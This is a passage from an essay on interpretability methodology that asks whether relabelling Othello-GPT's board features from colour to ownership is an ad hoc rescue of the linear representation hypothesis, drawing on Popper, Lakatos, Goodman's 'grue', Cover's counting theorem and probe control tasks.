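m = c·t.

Ownership is the XOR of colour and turn, just as colour is the XOR of ownership and turn. If a network stored h = c·u + t·v, linear probes would succeed on colour and fail on ownership. A researcher who started with relative labels would then get the nonlinear result and fix it by switching to black and white labels. The same kind of symmetry underlies the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", an invented colour term that switches from green to blue at a certain time.

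Up to a change of sign, m, t and c are the only yes-or-no variables that divide the four cases evenly. If a network stores any two of them along two directions, the third is nonlinear. The algebra therefore explains how relabelling can make a failed linear probe succeed, but it gives no reason to regard ownership as more basic than colour. We know from experiments that Othello-GPT represents ownership linearly and colour nonlinearly.

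Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a general treatment of such changes of variable. They describe a system by a set of variables and a rule for computing each one from others. A "recarving" replaces the variables with new ones without losing information, so each combination of old values corresponds to exactly one combination of new values. Replacing all the colours on an Othello board with ownership is a recarving if the description also includes whose turn it is. Without the turn, we couldn't tell whether "mine" meant black or white.

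Their example comes from a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. One way to solve it is to check the first pair, check the second pair, and compare the answers. Geiger and colleagues write this as a circuit of XNOR gates, which output 1 when their two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If we write +1 and −1 in place of their 1 and 0, XNOR is simply multiplication, and the circuit with inputs A₁ to A₄ becomes

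B₁ = A₁·A₂, B₂ = A₃·A₄, C = B₁·B₂.

A second circuit gives the same final answer by a different route:

D₁ = A₁·A₂, D₂ = A₁·A₂·A₃·A₄, C = D₂.

No variable in the second circuit records whether the second pair matches, and D₁ doesn't affect the output. But we can still translate the second circuit into the first by setting B₁ = D₁ and B₂ = D₁·D₂. This is the Othello formula with D₁ in place of the turn. The translation loses no information, because we can recover D₂ as B₁·B₂.

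The two descriptions differ in which changes they make simple. In the first circuit, fixing B₁ at +1 changes a single variable. Getting the same effect in the second circuit requires fixing D₁ at +1 and replacing the rule for D₂ with A₃·A₄. Similarly, in Othello, changing whose turn it is while keeping every disc's colour alters only t if the board is described by colour, but alters t and the owner of every disc if it is described by ownership. Immediately after Baldwin's edit, the turn had changed but the owners had not, so every disc had switched colour.

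Geiger and colleagues accept that the second circuit carries out the first one's method in a minimal sense, because the translation correctly predicts the effect of every change. They also acknowledge a strong intuition that it doesn't, and they trace this to the fact that we usually want an explanation to predict how a system will deal with new cases. Suppose a child who can compare shapes and faces by the first method learns to tell arrows apart. The child only has to feed the arrows into B₂, and the rest works as before. We have little reason to expect a description to extend to new cases like this if its variables are foreign to the way the system works.

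How much a recarving explains also depends on how freely the researcher can choose it. Geiger and colleagues recount a study of a neural network that had learned the pair-matching task. The researchers could not match the first circuit to the network by assigning groups of neurons to the variables, but they could after a mild, linear recarving, a rotation of the activation space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if the recarving is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched to almost any network that performs the task.

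A rotation, though, cannot make a failed linear probe succeed. Rotating the activation replaces its entries with weighted sums of the old entries. A linear probe then takes a weighted sum of those, which is still a weighted sum of the old entries, so it can recover only the labels it could recover before the rotation. To turn a nonlinear result into a linear one, the relabelling must include a nonlinear step, like the multiplication by t.

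The nonlinear step doesn't have to involve a second variable. In Wattenberg's example of a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects, squaring the label is enough to make the result linear. The example also differs from Othello in that how linear the result looks before relabelling depends heavily on the data. If the distances in the dataset run from 0 to 10, the best linear estimate of distance from that neuron is off by as much as 1.25. If they run from 10 to 11, it is never off by more than 0.006, because a short stretch of a curve is almost straight. If the label is only whether the objects are more than 5 units apart, distance and squared distance give the same result, since the squared distance is then more than 25. For many purposes, the choice between distance and squared distance is a matter of convenience, whereas in Othello, labelling by ownership instead of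 colour takes a linear probe's accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

### Labels that cannot fail

Some relabellings are certain to succeed. Pick any weights w, at random if you like, and define a label

y(x) = +1 if w·h(x) > 0, and −1 otherwise.

Choose any weights w and define a label y = w·h(x). The activation h(x) depends only on the input x, so y is a function of the input, just as a disc's colour is, and a linear probe with weights w predicts it perfectly. This works for every network, including one with random weights that was never trained on Othello. We therefore learn nothing about a particular network from the claim that *some* description of the input is linear in its activations. Evidence could refute the claim only if the claim named a specific label, as Lee and colleagues require.

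A label defined as the sign of w·h is trivially linear, and the same triviality can arise less obviously with any nonlinear probe that has one hidden layer. Such a probe first computes weighted sums of the activation's entries, and a linear probe could, by definition, read each of those sums. Whenever the nonlinear probe succeeds, one can therefore say that the network stores the sums linearly and the probe computes the label from them. If this reply were always legitimate, no nonlinear probe of this kind could provide evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

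In the Othello case the reply has some content, because the sum has a meaning outside the probe. The quantity m + t is +2 for my disc on black's turn, −2 for your disc on white's turn, and 0 for any white disc. Anyone who knows the rules can work it out from a list of moves without access to the network. For a probe with hundreds of hidden units, the only way to specify a given sum may be to list its weights, and then the new label only names a direction in activation space.

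Relabelling can always produce a linear result if the new label can depend on the activations. It may not if the researcher has to define the label in terms of the game alone, and one can then calculate how unlikely a linear result would be by chance.

### How often would a label be linear by luck?

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. Take n points in d dimensions. If each point gets one of two labels, there are 2ⁿ ways to label them all. Among these, the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate perfectly is

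C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)],

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The points have to be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that works by adding one point at a time. Start with a labelling of n points that some boundary separates, and add a new point. The boundary has to put the new point on one side or the other, so the old labelling extends in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some boundary that separates the old points can be made to pass exactly through the new one, because a tiny tilt will then put the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a particular point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that extend in both ways is C(n,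 d−1). Therefore

C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1),

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above.

For example, the four Othello corners lie in a plane, and the probe's added constant contributes one more dimension, so d is 3 and n is 4. By the formula, a linear probe can reproduce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two it cannot reproduce are colour and its reverse.

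The formula gives the same count for any arrangement of the points in general position. Cover and Efron, in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the underlying result to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, who counted the regions into which planes through a common point divide a space. If a network's activations are in general position, then, their arrangement can affect which labellings are linear but not how many.

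Othello-GPT's activations have 512 dimensions. With 512 positions or fewer, a linear probe can reproduce every possible labelling, so perfect accuracy on the positions used to fit the probe would not be evidence for any particular labelling. With 1,024 positions, it can reproduce exactly half of the possible labellings. The fraction falls to about 7 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ with 2,048 positions and around 10⁻²⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ with a million.

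Allowing a few errors makes little difference. The linear probe with relative labels has a 0.4% error rate, which corresponds to eight mistakes among 2,048 positions. Allowing up to eight mistakes multiplies the number of acceptable labellings by less than 10²², so they still make up a fraction below 10⁻⁹⁶ of all possible labellings. Testing a billion random labellings and keeping the best would multiply the chance of success by at most a billion, which still leaves practically no chance.

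These odds apply to a labelling picked at random from all 2ⁿ. They don't apply to sign(w·h), because its definition uses the activations. They also apply less well to labels that people propose, which follow patterns that almost all of the 2ⁿ labellings lack. For example, "E6 is mine" gives the same answer for many similar positions, and a network's activations tend to be similar for similar inputs, so a flat boundary is much more likely to fit this kind of label than a random one. Real activations may also cluster in ways that violate general position.

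Some labels are easy for linear probes because they are already close to linear in the input. Li and colleagues note that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves. Even a network with random weights preserves some of this information, because it turns each move into a vector and adds vectors together. The linear probes that Li and colleagues trained on such a network were right on 73.3% of squares after the first layer, far above chance even though the network had learned nothing. Knowing which squares are empty and guessing the colour of every disc would give almost the same score, 73.5%.

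## When is it ad hoc to change a hypothesis after a failed test?

A random labelling of a few thousand positions has practically no chance of being linear in Othello-GPT's activations. But researchers choose a new label deliberately, because the old one failed, and they can keep trying labels until one works. Philosophers of science have long argued about when such a change is legitimate. They usually call an illegitimate change "ad hoc", meaning that it was made only to save a hypothesis from a failed test and has no new testable consequences.

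After a linear probe fails, a defender of the linear representation hypothesis can change the label, as Nanda did when he replaced black and white with mine and yours. The defender can also keep the label and change what counts as "linear" so that the same activations pass. A third option is to blame an auxiliary assumption, which is anything else the test relied on, such as the choice of layer or the way the probe was trained. For example, Nanda noticed that the activation for the first move of a game is about 20 times as long as the others. Someone might suggest that these outliers ruined the colour probes, and could check by retraining the probes without the first move.

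All of these responses let a defender keep the sentence "networks store features linearly". A defender who changes the label gives up a specific claim about colour, and one who changes the meaning of "linear" gives up the old test. One who blames the outliers gives up neither, but must then predict that a cleaner version of the same test will succeed.

### Does the change make the hypothesis easier to refute?

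The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Popper (1959), in *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, accepts that one can't tell from a theory's wording alone whether it is falsifiable, because its supporters can always rescue it by adding an assumption, redefining a term, distrusting the experimenter or questioning the theorist's competence. Popper therefore proposes rules for how scientists should treat a theory when observations seem to contradict it.

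His rule for added assumptions is that they must make the theory more testable. A standard example is the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws, and some of them suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Their suggestion protected Newton's laws, but it also let astronomers predict where the planet would be, and observers found it in 1846.

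Popper allows scientists to redefine a term if the change is useful, but they must then examine the modified theory again "as if it were new". He forbids changing a word's usage without saying so. By these rules, Nanda could relabel the feature because he did so openly, but the claim that "the network stores ownership linearly" had to pass its own tests and could not rely on support from anything else.

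Popper also discusses an extreme kind of redefinition. The philosopher Hans Cornelius had treated lead's melting point, given as about 335 °C, as part of the definition of lead. Nothing could then refute the claim that lead melts at 335 °C, because a metal that melted at a different temperature would not count as lead, even if it resembled lead in every other way. Popper answered that we can identify lead separately, by its atomic number, and then we can be wrong about its melting point. The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis becomes irrefutable in the same way if "feature" means whatever a network stores along a direction. We can avoid this by specifying the feature separately, as we do when we define a label in terms of the game alone.

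The weak form, that *some* features are linear, is what Popper calls a purely existential claim, which one example can prove and no observation can contradict. Othello-GPT would have provided an example however the colour probes turned out, because linear probes can tell empty squares from occupied ones. Only the strong form needed defending, since a board that the network stored and used nonlinearly would have been a counterexample. Whether relabelling removes that counterexample depends on whether the network uses ownership rather than colour, which experiments can test.

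Verdicts of this kind are hard to get right, and Popper got one of his own examples wrong. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. They sent light back and forth along two perpendicular arms of equal length. If the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v in the direction of one arm, the round trip along that arm should take longer than the other by a factor of

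g = 1/√(1 − v²/s²),

where s is the speed of light. They found no such difference. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects shrink by exactly this factor in the direction of their motion, which would cancel the delay. Popper called this an unsatisfactory assumption with no falsifiable consequences, which merely restored agreement with the experiment.

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did have such consequences. If the arms have different lengths, L₁ and L₂, the contraction does not make the two times equal. They differ by

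2g(L₁ − L₂)/s,

and this should vary over the year as the Earth's speed through the ether changes. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had looked for the variation in 1932 and had not found it. So the contraction hypothesis, taken by itself, was testable and failed. Popper conceded the mistake in a footnote, though he added that the hypothesis was still less testable than special relativity and could illustrate "degrees of adhocness".

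Whether the ownership account is ad hoc depends on whether it has consequences beyond the probe result it was meant to explain, not on Nanda's motives. He writes that he is "very glad" he doesn't need to throw away his frameworks for thinking about models. FitzGerald and Lorentz also had a motive, which was to save the ether, but it did not determine whether their idea was testable. As Grünbaum's correction shows, someone has to work out the consequences of a changed hypothesis before calling the change ad hoc.

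### Does the change lead to new facts?

Imre Lakatos developed Popper's rules into a way of judging a whole series of theories. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) considers series in which each new version adds an assumption to the last one, or reinterprets its terms, to deal with an awkward result. A change is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts something that the old one made improbable or ruled out, and empirically progressive if some of these predictions also come true. Lakatos calls a change degenerating unless it is both. If someone only reinterprets the words, and the new version predicts less than the old one, they have removed the contradiction without explaining anything.

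Relabelling reinterprets terms, so the standard applies directly. The rival account was that Othello-GPT stores the board nonlinearly and that its later layers use it in that form. Someone who held this view had no reason to expect that the probe directions for black's turn would be nearly the reverse of those for white's turn, or that adding one fixed vector for "E6 is mine" would have the right effect on both players' turns. Both results follow naturally from the ownership account, and both turned out to be true.

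Lakatos also requires the new version to explain what the old one got right. The ownership account does this too, because a nonlinear probe can compute colour from ownership and turn. High accuracy on more random games would count for less, because Lakatos requires a new fact to be improbable given what people already knew. In his example, a person who has seen one white swan and correctly predicts that the next will be white has made no progress.

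Popper and Lakatos would judge the period before the relabelling differently. Popper held that a reproducible effect that contradicts a theory refutes it. Lakatos held that no experiment refutes a theory until someone has a better one, so on his view the failed colour probes gave the hypothesis's supporters no reason to stop looking for a linear description. That seems right in this case, but Lakatos also accepted that confirming a theory's new predictions "may take an indefinite time", so a researcher could try new labels for years and still describe the linear representation hypothesis as unrefuted.

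### Did Nanda predict the result or fit his hypothesis to it?

Evidence seems more impressive when a scientist predicted it than when the scientist already had it and built a theory to fit it, which philosophers call accommodation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), early writers counted a consequence of a theory as a prediction if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* (Dellsén, 2025) contrasts this with the view of John Worrall and others, who ask whether the theorist used the data to construct the theory.

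Nanda published an account of his research process, so we can separate the evidence he had before forming his hypothesis from the evidence he found afterwards. He knew that the colour probes had failed, and he had looked at a few neurons that made sense only with the colours reversed on alternate moves. His hypothesis accommodates this evidence. After guessing that the alternating turns were the problem, he was inclined to check more neurons, but he went straight to training a linear probe. The success of the separate probes for black's and white's turns is therefore a prediction by either definition.

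The attention heads that follow one player's moves are a mixed case. Nanda saw them before he formed the hypothesis but made sense of them only afterwards, so they played no part in forming it.

The order in which Nanda had his ideas cannot change what Othello-GPT computes, so it is not obvious why that order should matter. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or building a hypothesis to fit known data, is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. Overfitting means fitting accidental details of the data that will not recur. Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation Post Hoc Monsters and Novel Predictions*, quotes their remark that "Accommodation is easy", because one can always find some hypothesis that fits the data afterwards. Votsis gives the example of adding a term to a polynomial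 so that its curve passes through a stray data point. If the point was stray because of a measurement error, the new curve will usually predict the next measurement less accurately.

Suppose a researcher who has never thought about ownership tries labels of the form "the disc's colour, reversed on certain move numbers". The network receives at most 59 moves, so there are 2⁵⁹ such labels, or about 6 × 10¹⁷. Reversing nothing gives colour, and reversing every even move gives ownership, as long as nobody passes. A computer could search for the pattern of reversals that gives linear probes the highest accuracy.

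This would be entirely accommodation, but fairly safe. The search adds only 59 yes-or-no settings, which is very little compared with the information in thousands of games, and a pattern that fitted by luck would fail on held-out games. If the network stores ownership, the search should find the alternating pattern or its exact reverse, which only swaps the names "mine" and "yours". The ownership label would deserve nearly as much confidence if a computer had found it this way, because the number of free choices and the test on new games matter more than who thought of the label first.

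### "Mine" has the same form as "grue"

Held-out games come from the same source as the training games, so testing on them can't distinguish two labels that agree on every game from that source. Goodman's "grue" puzzle, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), is a general version of this problem.

Goodman called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before some future date T and it is green, or if nobody examines it before T and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Our observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second implies that emeralds first examined after T will be blue.

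Goodman argued that grue can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" the opposite way, as blue if examined before T and otherwise green. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define green as "grue if examined before T and otherwise bleen", and would think green was the artificial term.

"Mine" works in the same way. Nanda and colleagues define a disc as mine if it is black on an odd move or white on an even one. A player who describes the board by ownership would define a disc as black if it is mine on an odd move or yours on an even one. The two definitions are equally complicated, so if "mine" seems suspicious because it switches with the move number, "black" should seem just as suspicious to that player.

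But nobody can examine emeralds from after T yet, whereas a game of Othello has both odd and even moves. A linear probe trained only on odd moves is in Goodman's situation, because "black" and "mine" are the same label on those moves and its success supports both equally. Nanda's first probes were like this. He then tested the black-to-move probe on white's turns, which was like examining the later emeralds, and it worked when he swapped its "black" and "white" outputs. Ordinary data can therefore distinguish ownership from colour.

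The same puzzle arises for labels that differ only outside the data. "Mine" can be defined by odd and even moves or by whose turn it is, and the two definitions give opposite answers after a single pass. Nanda left out games with passes, so his results fit both definitions.

### Can the network's weights break the symmetry?

Goodman's solution was to make predictions with terms that people have already used successfully in many predictions. He called such terms entrenched, and "green" is far more entrenched than "grue". This doesn't help much with Othello-GPT, because people usually describe an Othello board in black and white, and linear probes failed for that description. Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions".

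A better answer is available for neural networks than for emeralds, because we can inspect the weights. A neuron responds to a weighted sum w·h of the activation, and its weights w are the same on every move. In the simplified picture from the last section, h = m·u + t·v, where m is ownership, t is the turn, and u and v are the directions that store them. So

w·h = m·(w·u) + t·(w·v).

If w lines up with u and is perpendicular to v, this reduces to m·(w·u). The neuron then responds to ownership in the same way on every turn. If we describe the board by colour, m becomes c·t, and the neuron responds to black discs on one move and white discs on the next, even though nothing in it has changed. If the network had stored colour along u instead, ownership would have been the awkward description. So the symmetry in the definitions does not carry over to the network.

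Neuron 1393, which led Nanda to the idea of ownership, is consistent with this account. When he later compared its input weights with the probe's directions, he found the same two conditions he had inferred from board positions (the opponent has D1 and the player to move has E2) and a third, that C0 is empty.

The comparison has a weakness, though. The weights are unlabelled, so Nanda needed a probe to interpret each direction, and a probe can be misleading. In an early draft, he plotted the output weights of some layer 4 neurons against the probe's directions for "empty" and concluded that each neuron computed whether a particular square was empty. He then realised that this was odd, because a square is empty unless someone has played there, and the network can compute that much earlier. The neurons' outputs were even closer to the directions that raise a square's score as the next move,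 with cosine similarities of around 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would be a perfect match). Since a move is legal only on an empty square, the probe had probably learned to use the network's move predictions as evidence of emptiness. A researcher who uses a probe to interpret weights can therefore mistake one variable for another that is correlated with it.

A follower of Goodman could also redescribe the activations by multiplying each one by −1 on even moves before analysing them. Colour, rather than ownership, would then lie along a single fixed direction. But to describe the network's behaviour correctly, we would also have to say that every weight acting on those activations changes sign on even moves. The predictions would be the same, but the weights are numbers in a computer's memory that nobody alters during a game. If we denied that a stored 0.3 is "the same number" one move later, we would have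 to doubt every other measurement too, and relabelling would be no more suspect than the rest of science.

We can't tell from the weights which description is correct in Wattenberg's squared-distance example, because every later weight acts on the same number under either one. Nanda and colleagues' remark that a natural feature may be in the eye of the beholder seems right for this example. It is less convincing for colour and ownership, because a direction that tracks one of them has to reverse its relation to the other every turn, which experiments can detect.

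### Changing what "linear" means

In Othello, the meaning of "linear" stayed fixed while the same kind of probe failed on colour and succeeded on ownership. But in a note in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah changes the definition. He argues that the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which he co-wrote, treated two claims as one: that each feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Work by Joshua Engels and colleagues on multidimensional features, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, had made the confusion obvious. A circle doesn't fit in one dimension, so it contradicts the first claim but not necessarily the second.

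Olah proposes using "linear representation" only for the second claim, which has two parts. One part, which he calls "composition as addition", is that when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors. The other, "intensity as scaling", is that as a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

By Popper's standard, this change makes the hypothesis less testable in one respect, because a circle is no longer a counterexample. But the new version still rules out a network that stores one meaning close to zero and a different one further out in the same direction. Under the new definition, a vector's length gives only the intensity of a feature, so a change of meaning has to appear as a change of angle.

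The best argument for Olah's change is that it keeps addition and scaling, the properties that matter to researchers. He thinks most work on reverse-engineering networks could easily adapt to multidimensional features. But if addition and scaling failed, it would be "back to the drawing board", and basic questions such as how to think about weights would be open again.

Olah also argues that definitions "can and should change" in research, and recommends Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*. The book's main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra (solids with flat faces), which states that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube with a cube-shaped hole inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube doesn't count, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. A more productive response is to find the step of the proof that fails for the hollow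 cube and turn it into an explicit condition of the theorem. Replying to every counterexample with "then it wasn't really a feature" would be monster-barring. Olah's revision is closer to the more productive response, because he asks which part of the old definition the research depends on.

Lakatos credits Popper with the view that an honest scientist says in advance what would make them give up a position. Olah explains what would be lost if linearity failed, but he doesn't name an experimental result that would convince him that it had.

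### Stating the claim so that it can fail

Lee and colleagues direct their criticism at the weak form of the hypothesis. Whenever someone finds a nonlinear feature, they object, a defender can redefine the features afterwards and reply, "well, that wasn't one of the *some* features!" Their remedy is to replace the general statement with the narrower claims from the first section, each about one label y in one model, place and dataset. Once researchers have also chosen a way of scoring errors and a tolerance ε, the claim is true if there are weights W and constants b for which

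average of loss(W·h(x) + b, y(x)) ≤ ε,

where the average runs over inputs x from the dataset. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is simply the error rate.

In the original Othello-GPT, with random games, linear probes at the best layer for each label have error rates of 25.0% for colour and 0.4% for ownership. With a tolerance of 5%, the claim about colour fails and the claim about ownership passes.

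Whether the claims pass depends on the tolerance. At 30%, both would pass. At 15%, the colour claim might be true even though every trained probe failed, because Lee and colleagues' condition requires only that suitable weights exist. By the last section's estimate, a linear rule gets about 87% of squares right, but training doesn't find this rule because it minimises a different loss. A tolerance of 5% avoids this problem, but researchers need to choose it before they see the results.

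Under this definition, nobody rescued a hypothesis in 2023. The claim about black and white is still false, and the claim about mine and yours, which is true, is a new one. It doesn't save the old claim from refutation, so the colour result can't be counted as a success.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, want researchers to also declare which changes to the activations count as mere changes of description. If any invertible linear transformation counts, a claim can be about what a linear probe can read, but not about the angle between two directions, because such a transformation can change that angle. In the Othello case, no linear transformation of the activations can turn colour into ownership, because that requires multiplying by the turn. The two labels therefore belong to different claims by this standard too.

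### Scoring two relabellings

Ownership differs from a label that is clearly ad hoc. A researcher could run the unsuccessful colour probe on 1,000 games, list every square it gets wrong, and define a square's "patched colour" as the probe's answer if the square is on the list and its real state otherwise. The probe would then have perfect accuracy on those games. Patched colour is a function of the input, as a label has to be, and the researcher could announce that Othello-GPT stores it linearly. But in any position outside those games, patched colour is the same as colour, so the accuracy returns to about 75%.

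| Criterion | Mine and yours | Patched colour |
|---|---|---|
| Popper: openly changed, and tested again as new | Yes, and it passed | Fails as soon as anyone tests it on new games |
| Lakatos: confirmed predictions that the rival account made unlikely | Reversed probe directions, and one vector that works on both turns | None |
| Hitchcock and Sober: protection against overfitting | One new label, checked on held-out games | One exception for every error |
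| Lee and colleagues: error rate on new games, with a tolerance of 5% | 0.4% | About 25% |
| The network's weights: same meaning on every move | Yes | No |

Popper requires added assumptions to increase testability. The Popper row leaves out that the ownership claim alone is about as testable as the colour claim it replaced. Testability increases when the ownership claim is combined with the claim that the network stores the turn separately. Together they imply that separate probes for each player's turn will succeed, that a single linear probe for colour will do little better than chance on the discs, and that changing the stored turn early in the network should change what it treats as "mine". The colour claim implied none of these.

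### How much credit does the general hypothesis earn?

The ownership claim passes, but it is harder to decide how this affects the idea that networks in general represent features linearly. Lee and colleagues' definition doesn't help, because it deals with one combination of model, label and data at a time. They warn that evidence about one feature doesn't establish anything about another. They also point out that physicists can gather evidence about the same universe for years, whereas a language model soon becomes outdated and researchers have to start on the next.

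Nanda thinks the general hypothesis deserves credit, and writes that the result shows its "real predictive power". The case for this is fairly good, because the hypothesis led both him and Olah to expect a simpler, linear variable behind the nonlinear probe's success. Wattenberg, who knew the original experiments well, expected the opposite.

However, Olah predicted only that *some* simpler variable would turn out to be linear. This is what Popper called a purely existential claim. Finding such a variable would prove Olah right, but if Nanda had found nothing in his 20 hours, Olah could have replied that Nanda hadn't looked hard enough.

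A successful new label can still be evidence for the general hypothesis, depending on how likely the success would have been if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that in a network with no particular tendency to store things linearly, each plausible new label has a 1% chance of turning out to be linear. A researcher who tries one label has a 1% chance of a misleading success, while one who tries 50 has about a 40% chance if the labels are independent. By his own account, Nanda had one new idea about the label and it worked, which is in his favour. But if many researchers try new labels on many networks and only the successes become well known, we have to count all of their attempts. The chance of a misleading success also depends on what people accept as a plausible label. If what counts as a natural feature really depends on the observer, that chance goes up and each success is weaker evidence.

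The forecast could have been much riskier. Suppose someone had predicted that the network stores one yes-or-no fact about each disc, which depends only on the disc's colour and whose turn it is, and is true in exactly two of the four combinations. Colour, ownership and the turn are the only such facts, apart from their opposites. Colour had already failed, and the turn is the same for every disc on the board. That would have left only ownership, and one more failed probe would have refuted the prediction.

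## Which tests separate a variable the network uses from a label that merely fits?

### The cost of searching

A researcher whose probe has failed can keep inventing labels until one works, so it matters how they found the one that did. Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it is called double dipping. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, traces complaints about this to the 1940s and notes that the practice is still common in neuroscience, genomics and ecology.

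According to *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026), the oldest and simplest remedy is to choose a hypothesis on one part of the data and test it on another. But splitting the data makes each part smaller, so real effects are easier to miss. This hardly matters for Othello, because a computer can generate as many random games as needed. It matters more for a label such as the birth years of famous people, because the number of famous people is limited.

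Testing on new games would rule out the last section's "patched colour", but it would not rule out a label defined as the sign of w·h for some chosen weights w, because a linear probe gets that label right on every game.

Testing on fresh data also doesn't reveal how many labels the researcher tried, and without that number we can't judge what a success implies about networks in general. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that twenty independent tests at the 5% level, on data with no real effect, will produce one false positive on average. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the 5% by the number of tests. Someone who searched all 2⁵⁹ ways of reversing the colours on certain moves would need a result with a probability below about 10⁻¹⁹ of arising by chance. Getting 99 discs right out of 100, each from a separate new game, would meet that threshold.

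The number of tests is often hard to establish, because a researcher who picks the metric, the cutoff or the subset of data after seeing results has effectively run many more tests than are reported. Nanda left out the first and last five moves of each game and trained his probes on one layer. Both choices were reasonable, and he disclosed them, but a different result might have prompted different ones. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends fixing such choices in advance and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones.

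Preregistration means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data, as *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes it. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of feature geometry in Google's Gemma language model, preregistered its prediction and found the reverse. A relabelling comes after a result, so a researcher can't preregister it for the first test. But before the second test, they can write down the new label, the layer, the tolerance and the expected effects of interventions.

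*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that the usual warnings about double dipping go too far. It holds that researchers can test a hypothesis on the data that inspired it if the new result is independent of the old one, and that the reasoning is circular only when they use the same result both to motivate the hypothesis and to support it. By this standard, Nanda could have trained his probes on the same games that gave him the idea, but he could not have counted the alternating neurons as further confirmation.

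All of these precautions guard against chance results, but chance is often the wrong baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on a language model with random weights and finds correlations with the sentiment of film reviews. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove those correlations, but it would not remove effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than the same method finds in a random network. The random-network baseline can itself be far above chance, as it was for linear probes on the untrained copy of Othello-GPT.

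### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag in every sentence. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones, which it can only memorise.

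On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its extra 0.1 percentage points on the real tags may therefore have come from the probe's flexibility. When Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy barely changed.

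Selectivity can mislead because a probe's ability to memorise random tags depends partly on the representation. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were slightly more accurate but less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one type of probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy. By selectivity it was the worst of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

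A bigger limitation here is that a control task measures how flexible the probe is, but not how much freedom the researcher had in choosing the label. The label sign(w·h) would do very well on this test, because a linear probe predicts it perfectly and does much worse on random labels.

The natural fix is to give the control labels the same freedom the researcher had. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does something similar in a different setting. Its probes predict whether a state from a language model's chain of reasoning will help the model answer, but they could score well just by detecting the state's position in the chain. One control therefore gives every state at a given position the same random label.

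Hewitt and Liang did not apply their method to relabelling, but an Othello version is easy to design. Each random label would reverse every disc's colour on a random set of move numbers. These labels have the same form as ownership, which reverses the colour on alternate moves. If the simplified picture from earlier is right, the activation is h = m·u + t·v, with ownership m and turn t stored along separate directions. A linear probe can then recover only m, so it does well only if the random pattern is close to the alternating one or its reverse. If all 59 moves count equally, the probe would get about 55% of discs right on average, and only one pattern in about 50 billion would take it to 90%. The ownership probe gets more than 99% of all squares right. If real probes trained on the random labels behaved as calculated, the freedom to choose a pattern of reversals could not explain that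 accuracy.

This control works only if it covers the labels the researcher would have accepted. If Nanda had also been willing to try labels based on a disc's neighbours, or on how often it had flipped, the controls would have to include those too, but nobody can list every label a researcher might have tried.

### Paying for the label in bits

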